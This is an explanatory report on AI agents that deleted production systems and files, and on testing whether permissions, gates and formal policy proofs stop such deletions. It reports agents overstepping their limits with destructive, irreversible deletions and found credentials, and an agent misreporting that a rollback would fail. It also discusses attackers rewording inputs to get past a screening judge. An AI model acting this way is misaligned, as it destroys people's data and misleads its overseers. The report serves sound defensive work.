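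### Amazon's Kiro, December 2025

Amazon blamed a December incident on access settings and denied that AI was the cause. According to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, engineers at Amazon Web Services let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a system that customers use to look up their costs. Four people familiar with the matter said Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours.

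In a statement that TechTarget dates to 20 February 2026, Amazon attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It confirmed that the event affected AWS Cost Explorer in one of its 39 regions. It also said a misconfigured role (a set of permissions attached to a user or program) could cause the same problem with any developer tool or manual change. Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had chosen to delete the environment.

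The two accounts are compatible on the main point, because the role could have been too broad and the agent could also have made a drastic choice. Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Employees told the newspaper that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person using them, and that the engineers had not needed the second person's approval that is normally required.

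The accounts do conflict over a second incident. Employees described another outage, involving Amazon's Q Developer assistant. Amazon told the newspaper that "in both instances" the cause was user error and that the second did not affect a customer-facing service. It later called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Too little is public about that event to include it here.

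Amazon says it responded by adding numerous safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production, and it told the Financial Times that staff training was another. If one wrong role had been the only fault, correcting it would have been enough. Peer review is useful because another role may be wrong later.

### Two cases from autumn 2026

In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an agent had deleted the finished edit of a season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show. According to Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent*, the production company, Mastiff, had given an agent access to its server shortly before the files vanished. The raw footage survived, but the editors must cut the season again, and the premiere has moved from 22 November to 2027.

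It is not established that an AI agent deleted the TV show's edit. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports that the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor". That could mean that a person deleted the files, or that a person gave an agent too much access. Digital Trends adds that TV4's programme director did not entirely rule out that AI played a part. Everyone agrees that the backup failed.

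Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes the other case. William Baude of the University of Chicago asked Claude to update page numbers in old lecture notes and went to lunch. He came back to a message saying that Claude had accidentally deleted his current syllabus and a set of class notes, but he recovered the files from Dropbox, an online storage service.

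Baude's agent and PocketOS's agent both had more access than their jobs required. The outcomes differed because Dropbox had a copy of Baude's files and could restore them as soon as Baude asked, whereas PocketOS had to wait more than a day for a recovery that nobody had promised.

### One measure at a time

For each case, the table shows whether adding one measure, with everything else unchanged, would have prevented or reversed the loss. Answers marked "Inferred" are judgements about what would have happened. The others are based on what did happen or on the companies' own statements.

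| Case | Clearer instruction | Narrower permission | Gate | Limit in the outside service | Separate backups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Unclear | Yes, if the token could only manage domains (inferred) | Yes, if it recognised the request as a deletion (inferred) | Yes; Railway says the same call is now reversible for 48 hours | Yes, except for data newer than the last copy (inferred) |
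| Replit | No; the agent had eleven emphatic warnings | Yes, if the agent could not write to live data (inferred) | Yes, if it refused changes during the freeze (inferred) | No separate service; Replit ran both agent and database | Yes; Lemkin was able to recover the data |
| Amazon | Unclear | Yes, on Amazon's account of the cause | Yes, if a second person had objected (inferred) | No outside service involved | Probably not, because the reported loss was time (inferred) |
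| *The Challenge Sverige* | Unclear | Yes, if an agent deleted the files (inferred) | Yes, if an agent deleted the files (inferred) | Unclear | Yes, whoever deleted the files (inferred) |
| Baude's files | Unclear | Yes, if the agent could edit but not delete (inferred) | Yes, if it refused deletions (inferred) | Yes; Dropbox could restore the files | Yes; Dropbox also served as the backup |

A clearer instruction is the only measure not rated "yes" for any of these failures, partly because nobody knows what most of the agents had been told. A better instruction might have worked at PocketOS, where a rule against deleting any storage would at least have covered the action. But the Replit case shows that an operator gains little by repeating a rule that nothing enforces.

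Narrower permissions look like the best option, since they would have helped in every case, assuming an agent was responsible. But the conditions in the table matter. PocketOS apparently could not get a token limited to domains, and SaaStr had no second database. The users could have chosen other products or kept the credentials elsewhere, but changing one setting would not have fixed the problem.

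The gate is the hardest to judge. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation, which describes "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop shell commands or tool calls that would damage production. It is unclear why they did not stop this one. The agent sent its request with an ordinary command for contacting web addresses. A gate that checked only for familiar dangerous commands, such as one that deletes files, could have treated it as a harmless web request. To catch the deletion, the gate would have had to check the body of the request and identify "volumeDelete" as destructive.

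A limit in the service avoids that difficulty because Railway knows exactly what its own operations do. It also covers an agent that uses a stolen or misplaced token. The limit applies to every customer, including one whose script deletes old volumes on purpose, but a 48-hour delay is a sensible compromise because the script can still run and the customer can still change their mind.

Unlike the other measures, backups work even if nobody knows what went wrong. They are the only measure in the table that would have rescued *The Challenge Sverige* whether an agent or an editor deleted the files. But the table's ranking is based on cases where data was deleted. If the PocketOS agent had published the customers' records instead of deleting them, neither a backup nor a 48-hour delay would have helped.

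### Ordinary errors with known remedies

On one reading, these are familiar mistakes. System administrators knew long before agents existed that a credential should grant only the access required for its task, that test systems should be separate from live ones, and that a backup should not be stored with the original. A participant in the Railway forum thread wrote that other customers should be fine as long as they keep production keys out of random files. In July 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached the systems of outside organisations during tests, it also pointed to misconfiguration.

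The remedies work, as far as anyone can tell. Replit's separation closes the direct route that its agent used, and Railway's change covers the exact request that deleted PocketOS's volume. An operator who dismissed these lessons because agents are a new technology would repeat easily avoided errors.

"Configuration error" suggests that somebody had a correct setting available and chose the wrong one. The term fits Amazon's role. It fits PocketOS only in part, because Crane did not know that the token could delete volumes, and Railway's own writer accepts that the company made this hard to see. By NIST's standard for configuration settings, PocketOS had a setting but no control, since nobody there had chosen or documented what the token allowed. The term hardly fits Replit, because the database was shared by design.

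Amazon is also right that any tool could have caused the same problem, but that doesn't show that the AI made no difference to this failure. Gizmodo replies that a person could have made the error, but an agent did. The failure required both the engineer's excessive permission and the agent's decision to use it, and Amazon names only the permission as the cause in its statement.

The more important question is whether agents make old mistakes more dangerous. PocketOS's token sat unnoticed in its file until the agent looked for a credential. A human engineer with a staging problem would probably not have searched unrelated files for a key, and would have paused before deleting storage. Abdelwahab similarly argues that agents work faster, take more steps and cannot reliably tell what depends on the resource they are about to delete. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence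 that mistakes were more frequent with AI tools. Neither PocketOS nor Amazon has published figures that would settle the question.

### One wrong setting away from a loss

The opposite reading is that a system was never under control if one wrong setting could defeat it. Crane comes close to this view, calling the outcome "not only possible but inevitable" and concluding that enforcement has to be in the services an agent can reach, not in text the model is supposed to obey.

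"Inevitable" is too strong, because the same token and API had presumably existed for some time without a disaster. The whole reading is also too strict if taken literally, since a mistaken administrator can defeat almost any system by changing one setting, such as a database permission. A standard that no operator can meet does not help anyone choose between two designs.

The lack of a working safeguard once the agent had the token was a bigger problem at PocketOS than the token itself. The permission check approved the agent's request, and Railway deleted the volume immediately. None of PocketOS's apparent layers of protection, including written rules, Cursor's guardrails and regular backups, was an enforcing control that stopped this deletion. Only the backups were meant to help after a deletion, and they were stored on the volume that the agent deleted.

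Suppose a permission is wrong in one of every 100 installations, and a backup turns out to be unusable in one of every 20. If the two faults are independent, both occur in

1/100 × 1/20 = 1/2,000

of installations. If the agent's credential can delete the backup too, a wrong permission exposes both, and the figure is back to one in 100. The numbers are invented, but they show why two measures can give no more protection than one.

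This suggests a workable standard under which an operator can rely on a single setting to protect something easy to restore, as Baude in effect did with his notes. If a loss would be permanent or would affect other people, at least two measures should have to fail first, and no credential the agent can reach should be able to defeat both. PocketOS did not meet this standard on the day of the deletion, although each of its settings was common. It could have done its part by exporting its data to storage that the token did not cover.

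The three companies' responses fit this explanation better than the simpler one that users were careless. Railway changed what its API does, Replit separated its databases, and Amazon required a second person. All three added protections that still work when somebody is careless, rather than only telling their customers or staff to be careful with settings.

### Why incidents cannot give failure rates

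The security company Cyera has collected far more cases, and its *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 in which agents did damage with no attacker involved. According to RIAMO's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, a Russian news report on the research, Cyera examined 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026, of which 344 concerned companies. It found actual damage in 137, caused in 65 of those by deleted data.

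Deletion occurred in 47% of the reported cases with damage, but these figures don't show how often agents delete things they shouldn't. Calculating that rate would require the number of sessions in which agents could have done so, which nobody has counted. The 65 deletions would be one in about 15,000 if there were a million such sessions, or one in about 15 million if there were a billion.

The 65 is uncertain too, because an incident becomes public only when someone has a reason to publicise it. Crane wanted Railway to respond and other customers to take notice. The Amazon interruption reached the press through employees, and the Swedish case through unnamed sources. A company that restores a deleted table from the previous night's backup has no reason to announce it, and a deletion refused by a gate is recorded in a private log.

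The records that do exist can be unreliable. The OECD's entry on PocketOS still lists "significant data loss", although Railway says it recovered everything. The AI Incident Database mentions the recovery, but its entry rests on three reports. Many press articles repeat the same original post, so counting incidents by article would count one deletion dozens of times.

A collection of failures also can't show which settings cause them. According to RIAMO, the agents in Cyera's cases nearly always had access to a command line or a code repository and did not ask for confirmation of dangerous commands. But coding agents need that access for most of their work, so agents in many sessions where nothing went wrong would have had it too. Learning whether the access raises the risk would require comparing agents that have it with agents that don't, on similar work.

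Cyera, which sells security products for AI systems, also estimates that requiring a person to confirm irreversible actions would have prevented most of the 344 cases. This assumes that people would have refused the requests, and the experiments on approval prompts give good reason to doubt that. To find out how often a gate fails, an operator has to send it forbidden requests and count the ones that get through.

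## How to verify that a control works

People often say that a control "works" without meaning that it stops forbidden requests. They may mean only that the company has a written rule, or that somebody has switched the gate on. The retailer could make four separate claims about its rule against deleting production data, and evidence for one does little to support the next.

### Four claims about one rule

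| Claim | Evidence that supports it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The rule is written down | The policy document or system prompt, with its date and owner | No software applies the rule |
| The setting is in place | An export of the configuration, or a screenshot | The running software ignores the setting, or another setting overrides it |
| The mechanism applies the setting | An attempted deletion that the mechanism refuses | Another route to the data is open |
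| The control reduces harm | A comparison of losses with and without the control | The result does not hold for another model, job or attacker |

SC Media's *AI control points* recommends matching each written requirement to the place in the software that enforces it, and calls a requirement with no such place "a documentation artifact, not a control". NIST's definition is broader and includes written policies, but the exercise is useful under either definition because it shows which rules no software enforces.

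A screenshot of a settings page supports only the claim that a setting is in place. It shows what the page displayed at one moment, not what the running software did with the value. For example, a screenshot of OpenClaw's sandbox options could look the same whether the sandbox was on or off. It also would not show a second credential that the agent can reach.

OpenClaw's audit command can catch that kind of mismatch, and its "deep" option also attempts a live probe of the Gateway. The probe does not test whether the agent can delete an order.

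Somebody has to attempt the forbidden action to show that the mechanism applies the setting. Auditors treat such a test as evidence of operating effectiveness, but they also want evidence that the control kept working over a period of time.

It is hardest to show that a control reduces harm. Suppose the gate refused 200 deletions last month. Some may have been legitimate, like nearly all the calls the baggage gate refused in the airline experiment. After other refusals, the agent may have deleted the same rows another way. To find out whether the gate reduced harm, the retailer would have to run similar jobs with and without it in a copy of its systems, and count the orders lost and the jobs finished. Scoring the calls of an agent that runs without a gate isn't enough, because a refusal changes what the agent does next. An operator that hasn't made the comparison can still claim that the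 gate refuses deletions, which may be all it needs to know before connecting the agent.

### Testing "this agent cannot delete production data"

Asking the agent to delete an order is a poor test of the gate. If the model declines, no tool call reaches the gate, and the tester learns only about the model. Most of the test therefore runs without the model.

The tester first needs a recent backup that somebody has restored successfully, and a marked dummy order in each production table, so that a successful deletion does no damage. Some commands, such as those that remove a whole table or storage volume, cannot be limited to one row, so the tester should try them on a copy of the system with the same permissions.

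1. List every route to the action. The list starts from the outcome, a production order that no longer exists, and works backwards. Besides an ordinary deletion, somebody can empty the table, remove it, overwrite its rows, or delete a customer record whose removal takes the orders with it. At PocketOS, the route was a request to the hosting company. For each route, the tester notes which tools and credentials could carry it out, including passwords in files the agent can read, scheduled scripts it can edit and other agents it can instruct.

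2. Attempt each route directly. A person or a script uses the agent's own credentials, on the machine where the agent runs, to send the command. The tester has to test each layer separately. If the gate refuses the command first, the test shows nothing about the database permission behind it, so a second attempt should go straight to the database. A command can also fail because of a typing error or a lost connection. To rule this out, the tester sends the same command from an account that has permission and checks that the dummy order disappears.

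3. Confirm the refusal in the outside system's log. The database's own record should show the account, the time, the attempted statement and the refusal. If it has no record of the attempt, either something else stopped the command or the database does not log refusals. SC Media's version of this test also checks whether the attempt triggers an alert.

4. Take the gate offline and send a harmless call that the gate would normally allow. If the call still runs, the gate fails open or the tool has a route around it. The tester should repeat this with the gate running but its rule file missing, and again with the records it consults out of reach, because software can handle each fault differently.

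5. Check who can change the rule. The tester lists the accounts that can edit the gate's rules, the database permissions and the dummy order's table, then tries to make a change from the agent's account. That attempt should fail too.

6. Send legitimate actions and check that they pass. The agent must still be able to delete test orders and read production ones.

7. Repeat the test after each change of model, tool or permission. A new model does not change the database's answer to a given command, but it may try routes that the old one never tried. A new tool may add a route, and a new permission may open one that was closed. Updates to the harness count as well, since they can change a default. The retailer can automate much of this with a script that tries to delete the dummy order every night and raises an alarm if it succeeds.

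The log matters because the agent's own report is unreliable. Replit's agent told its user that a rollback would not work when it did. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive of the security company Mitiga, recommends treating an agent's account as a claim and the receiving system's log as the evidence. The same article reports that a false tip one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. If the police had kept their logs for only 30 days, the record of its arrival would have been gone by then.

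Direct attempts cover only the routes somebody has listed. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) jointly published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents. It advises them to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". It recommends that both people and AI systems attack the controls before anyone relies on them, but that AI systems do so only where an action outside the test's scope could not harm critical systems. The retailer could follow this by setting up an isolated copy of its systems and giving an agent a job there that seems to require a production deletion. It would then add any new route the agent finds to the list for direct testing.

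A past incident can also provide test cases. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the three agencies advise checking that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did. To test a gate with fixed rules, the retailer should resend the recorded tool calls rather than give the model the same job again, because the model might take a different path and never make the dangerous call.

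If one deletion succeeds, the rule fails, however many other routes the mechanisms blocked. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to actions that language models recommend in industrial plants. A recommendation that fails any essential check gets no overall score, so good results on other checks cannot make up for it. A pass means only that one proposed action met one version of a plant's rules under the recorded conditions. The retailer should report its result just as narrowly, for example that on a given date, with given versions of the harness and permissions, attempts to delete a dummy order with the agent's credentials failed by all nine listed routes.

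### Legitimate actions must still pass

A gate that refuses everything would pass the deletion test because it would block every attempt, just as blocking everything satisfied Ray's statistical guarantee. Results for forbidden actions therefore mean little without results for permitted ones.

The most useful permitted actions to test are those that come close to breaking the rule. The retailer's list might include deleting an order from a test table whose name resembles a production table's, cancelling an order that hasn't shipped, and correcting a production address. Calls from past jobs that people have checked are also good test cases, because they reflect what the agent does in practice. If the gate can ask a person, the expected answer for each test should be allow, refuse or ask. Misra and colleagues likewise count holding back or referring a decision to someone else as a correct action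 when the evidence is poor or the system lacks authority.

Mistaken refusals can also weaken the control later, because an engineer whose agent cannot finish its work has a reason to give it a stronger credential or turn the gate off. If the retailer tests both permitted and forbidden actions after every change, it can find a bad rule before its engineers run into it.

### What 300 clean trials show

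A database permission produces the same result every time. If the database rejects a deletion from the agent's account, the tester learns almost nothing by sending the same statement another 299 times and should instead try other ways to delete the data. The number of trials matters when a model or a person makes the decision, because either can answer the same question differently from one trial to the next.

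Suppose the retailer tests the judge that screens outgoing emails for personal data. It sends 300 emails that contain such data, and the judge blocks them all. If the judge's true miss rate is p, the chance that it blocks every email in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

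p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the breach rate | Breaches this allows in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

300 clean trials are still consistent with a breach rate as high as 1%, or 100 breaches in 10,000 attempts. The true rate may be much lower, even zero, but the trials cannot show that. If the judge misses one email in the 300, that upper bound rises to about 1.6%. If the retailer then changes the judge's prompt to fix the fault, it must restart the count, because the earlier trials tested a different version.

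The trials also have to be independent, as with the repeated scenarios in the benchmark by Li and colleagues. If the judge gives every copy of a message the same verdict, 30 messages sent ten times each give an upper bound on the miss rate of about 10%, not 1%. Emails without personal data don't count as trials of the miss rate.

The same formula applies to mistaken refusals. If the judge passes all 300 harmless emails in a test, it may still block up to 1% of such emails in use. A retailer that sends 20,000 a day could have 200 of them blocked.

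### When an attacker chooses the inputs

Like Ray's guarantee, the bound no longer holds when an attacker chooses inputs unlike those in the test.

Suppose one in every 1,000 ways of wording a request gets past the judge. A tester who tries 300 wordings at random has a 74% chance of finding none of them, since 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74. An attacker who tries 3,000 has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. By reusing it, the attacker can then breach the control close to 100% of the time, although the average over all wordings is still one in 1,000.

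Ray therefore calls a gate "certified" only if it enforces its rule exactly when the facts it relies on are correct, or limits average risk under stated assumptions. A certified gate may still fail to recognise some harmful actions. He also shows that results from a test without attackers hold under attack only if the operator allows a margin. If rewording could lower a breach's score by at most 15 points, for instance, an operator could lower the threshold from 50 to 35, though this would block more legitimate emails. But somebody has to justify the 15-point limit, and an attacker may find a rewording that lowers the score further.

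Tests by people trying to break the judge are more relevant here, but their results don't give a breach rate. A useful report lists who the testers were, how long they had, what they knew about the system and what their best attack achieved. If they failed to break it, the retailer knows only that this much effort was not enough.

The retailer also has to decide whether an attack counts as a failure of control. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant action that nobody instructed, and they treat an action caused by prompt injection as instructed. The distinction is useful for studying how models behave, but an operator that recorded only these incidents could report none while outsiders repeatedly steered its agent. TechRadar calls the definition a blind spot. Both kinds of incident belong in the retailer's count, because it loses the order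 whether or not an attacker caused the deletion.

### What a formal proof covers

A proof can cover every possible request, which no number of trials can. Cedar, the policy language from Amazon, makes such proofs practical by keeping policies simple enough for software to analyse. In Cedar, the retailer's rule could be:

`forbid (principal == Agent::"orders", action == Action::"delete", resource in Database::"production");`

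The principal is whoever makes the request. Cedar refuses any request that matches a "forbid" rule, even if another rule permits it. So Cedar will never answer "allow" when this agent asks to delete anything in the production database, whatever else the policy contains.

For more complicated policies, analysis tools translate the rules into logical formulas, and a program called a solver searches for a request that would break a stated property. If no such request exists, the solver can prove it. These tools are particularly useful for checking whether a new version of a policy permits anything that the old one refused. The retailer could run this check before every change of permissions and get either an example of a newly permitted request or a proof that there is none.

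Cedar's developers also wrote a mathematical model of how the language reaches decisions and proved properties of that model with Lean, a system for checking proofs by computer. They proved, for example, that a "forbid" rule always prevails. Customers run separate code, which the developers compare with the model on large numbers of random inputs. The evidence that the proofs apply to the running program therefore comes from testing, though far more testing than an operator could do.

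The retailer can have a valid proof about this policy and still lose its orders. Cedar only returns a decision, so the harness has to request one before each call and enforce it. The harness also has to describe the call correctly. If the agent sends a deletion through a general query tool and the harness labels it "query", the rule does not match. Somebody must also have listed the orders table as part of the production database. If the agent uses an engineer's token, Cedar may treat the engineer as the principal. The PocketOS agent sent its request directly to the hosting company with a token it had found, so a policy check in its harness might never have received the request.

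A proof also cannot show that the retailer chose the right rule. The rule above does not cover overwriting an order, which could do as much damage as deleting it. A proof and the direct test work best together, because the proof covers all the requests that reach the policy, while the test checks whether dangerous commands reach it and whether the software carries out the policy's decision.

### Who has to verify, as of December 2026

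NIST is working on a standard that operators could use to determine which controls an agent needs. It plans a series of control overlays, which NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes as fully specified sets of controls and guidance adapted from a general baseline. The controls in these overlays come from SP 800-53. The series would include one overlay for single agents and another for multi-agent systems.

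Neither agent overlay exists yet. NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed both as "proposed use cases" in early December 2026. The only draft text on the page was an annotated outline from January for the predictive AI overlay. The main change in October was to the project's name, after an executive order told US agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". An operator can still use SP 800-53 and NIST's general assessment methods, but must work out for itself how they apply to an agent.

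The joint practices from NIST, NSA and CISA come closer to specifying how to test whether controls work. The agencies recommend testing before deployment and, after an incident, confirming that monitors, logs, network allowlists, shutdown mechanisms and permission restrictions work before restarting an agent. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies also want independent external auditors to assess an organisation's controls, monitoring and detection, and policies for shutting agents down when a monitor fails.

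The agencies wrote these voluntary practices mainly for developers and evaluators, and say only that they "may also apply to deployers". They recommend testing controls but don't specify a number of attempts or an acceptable failure rate. They also list clear instructions to the agent as a technical control, alongside network allowlists, so an organisation could follow the recommendation without adding anything that stops a forbidden action.

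The White House accord of 29 September 2026 concerns the companies that build the most capable models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI agreed to four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

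Under the White House AI accord, auditors are to assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A review of documents or settings could not properly establish this. But according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord neither creates a common government-appointed auditor nor specifies a single testing method. One company's auditor could attempt forbidden actions while another's relied on interviews and screenshots, and both could report that the controls operate as intended.

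The companies and the administration set some dates on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The companies also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and each aims to have its board committee review compliance by then. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) adds that the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, and that the participants stressed the need to develop standards for auditing the controls. The auditors may start work a month before there are minimum standards to audit against, and nobody has given a date for the auditing standards.

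Illinois SB 315 will require independent audits starting in 2028. How much they reveal about agents will depend on what the auditors have to do. Auditors can confirm that rules exist by reading a developer's policies, but to tell whether the controls enforce those rules, they have to attempt forbidden actions or examine records of someone else's attempts.

The retailer builds no models, so the accord places no duty on it. Pressure may come from its customers and insurers instead. The National Law Review article predicts that the agencies' practices will become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, and that their definitions will appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation. That prediction gives operators a reason to keep dated records of refused test deletions as well as copies of their settings.
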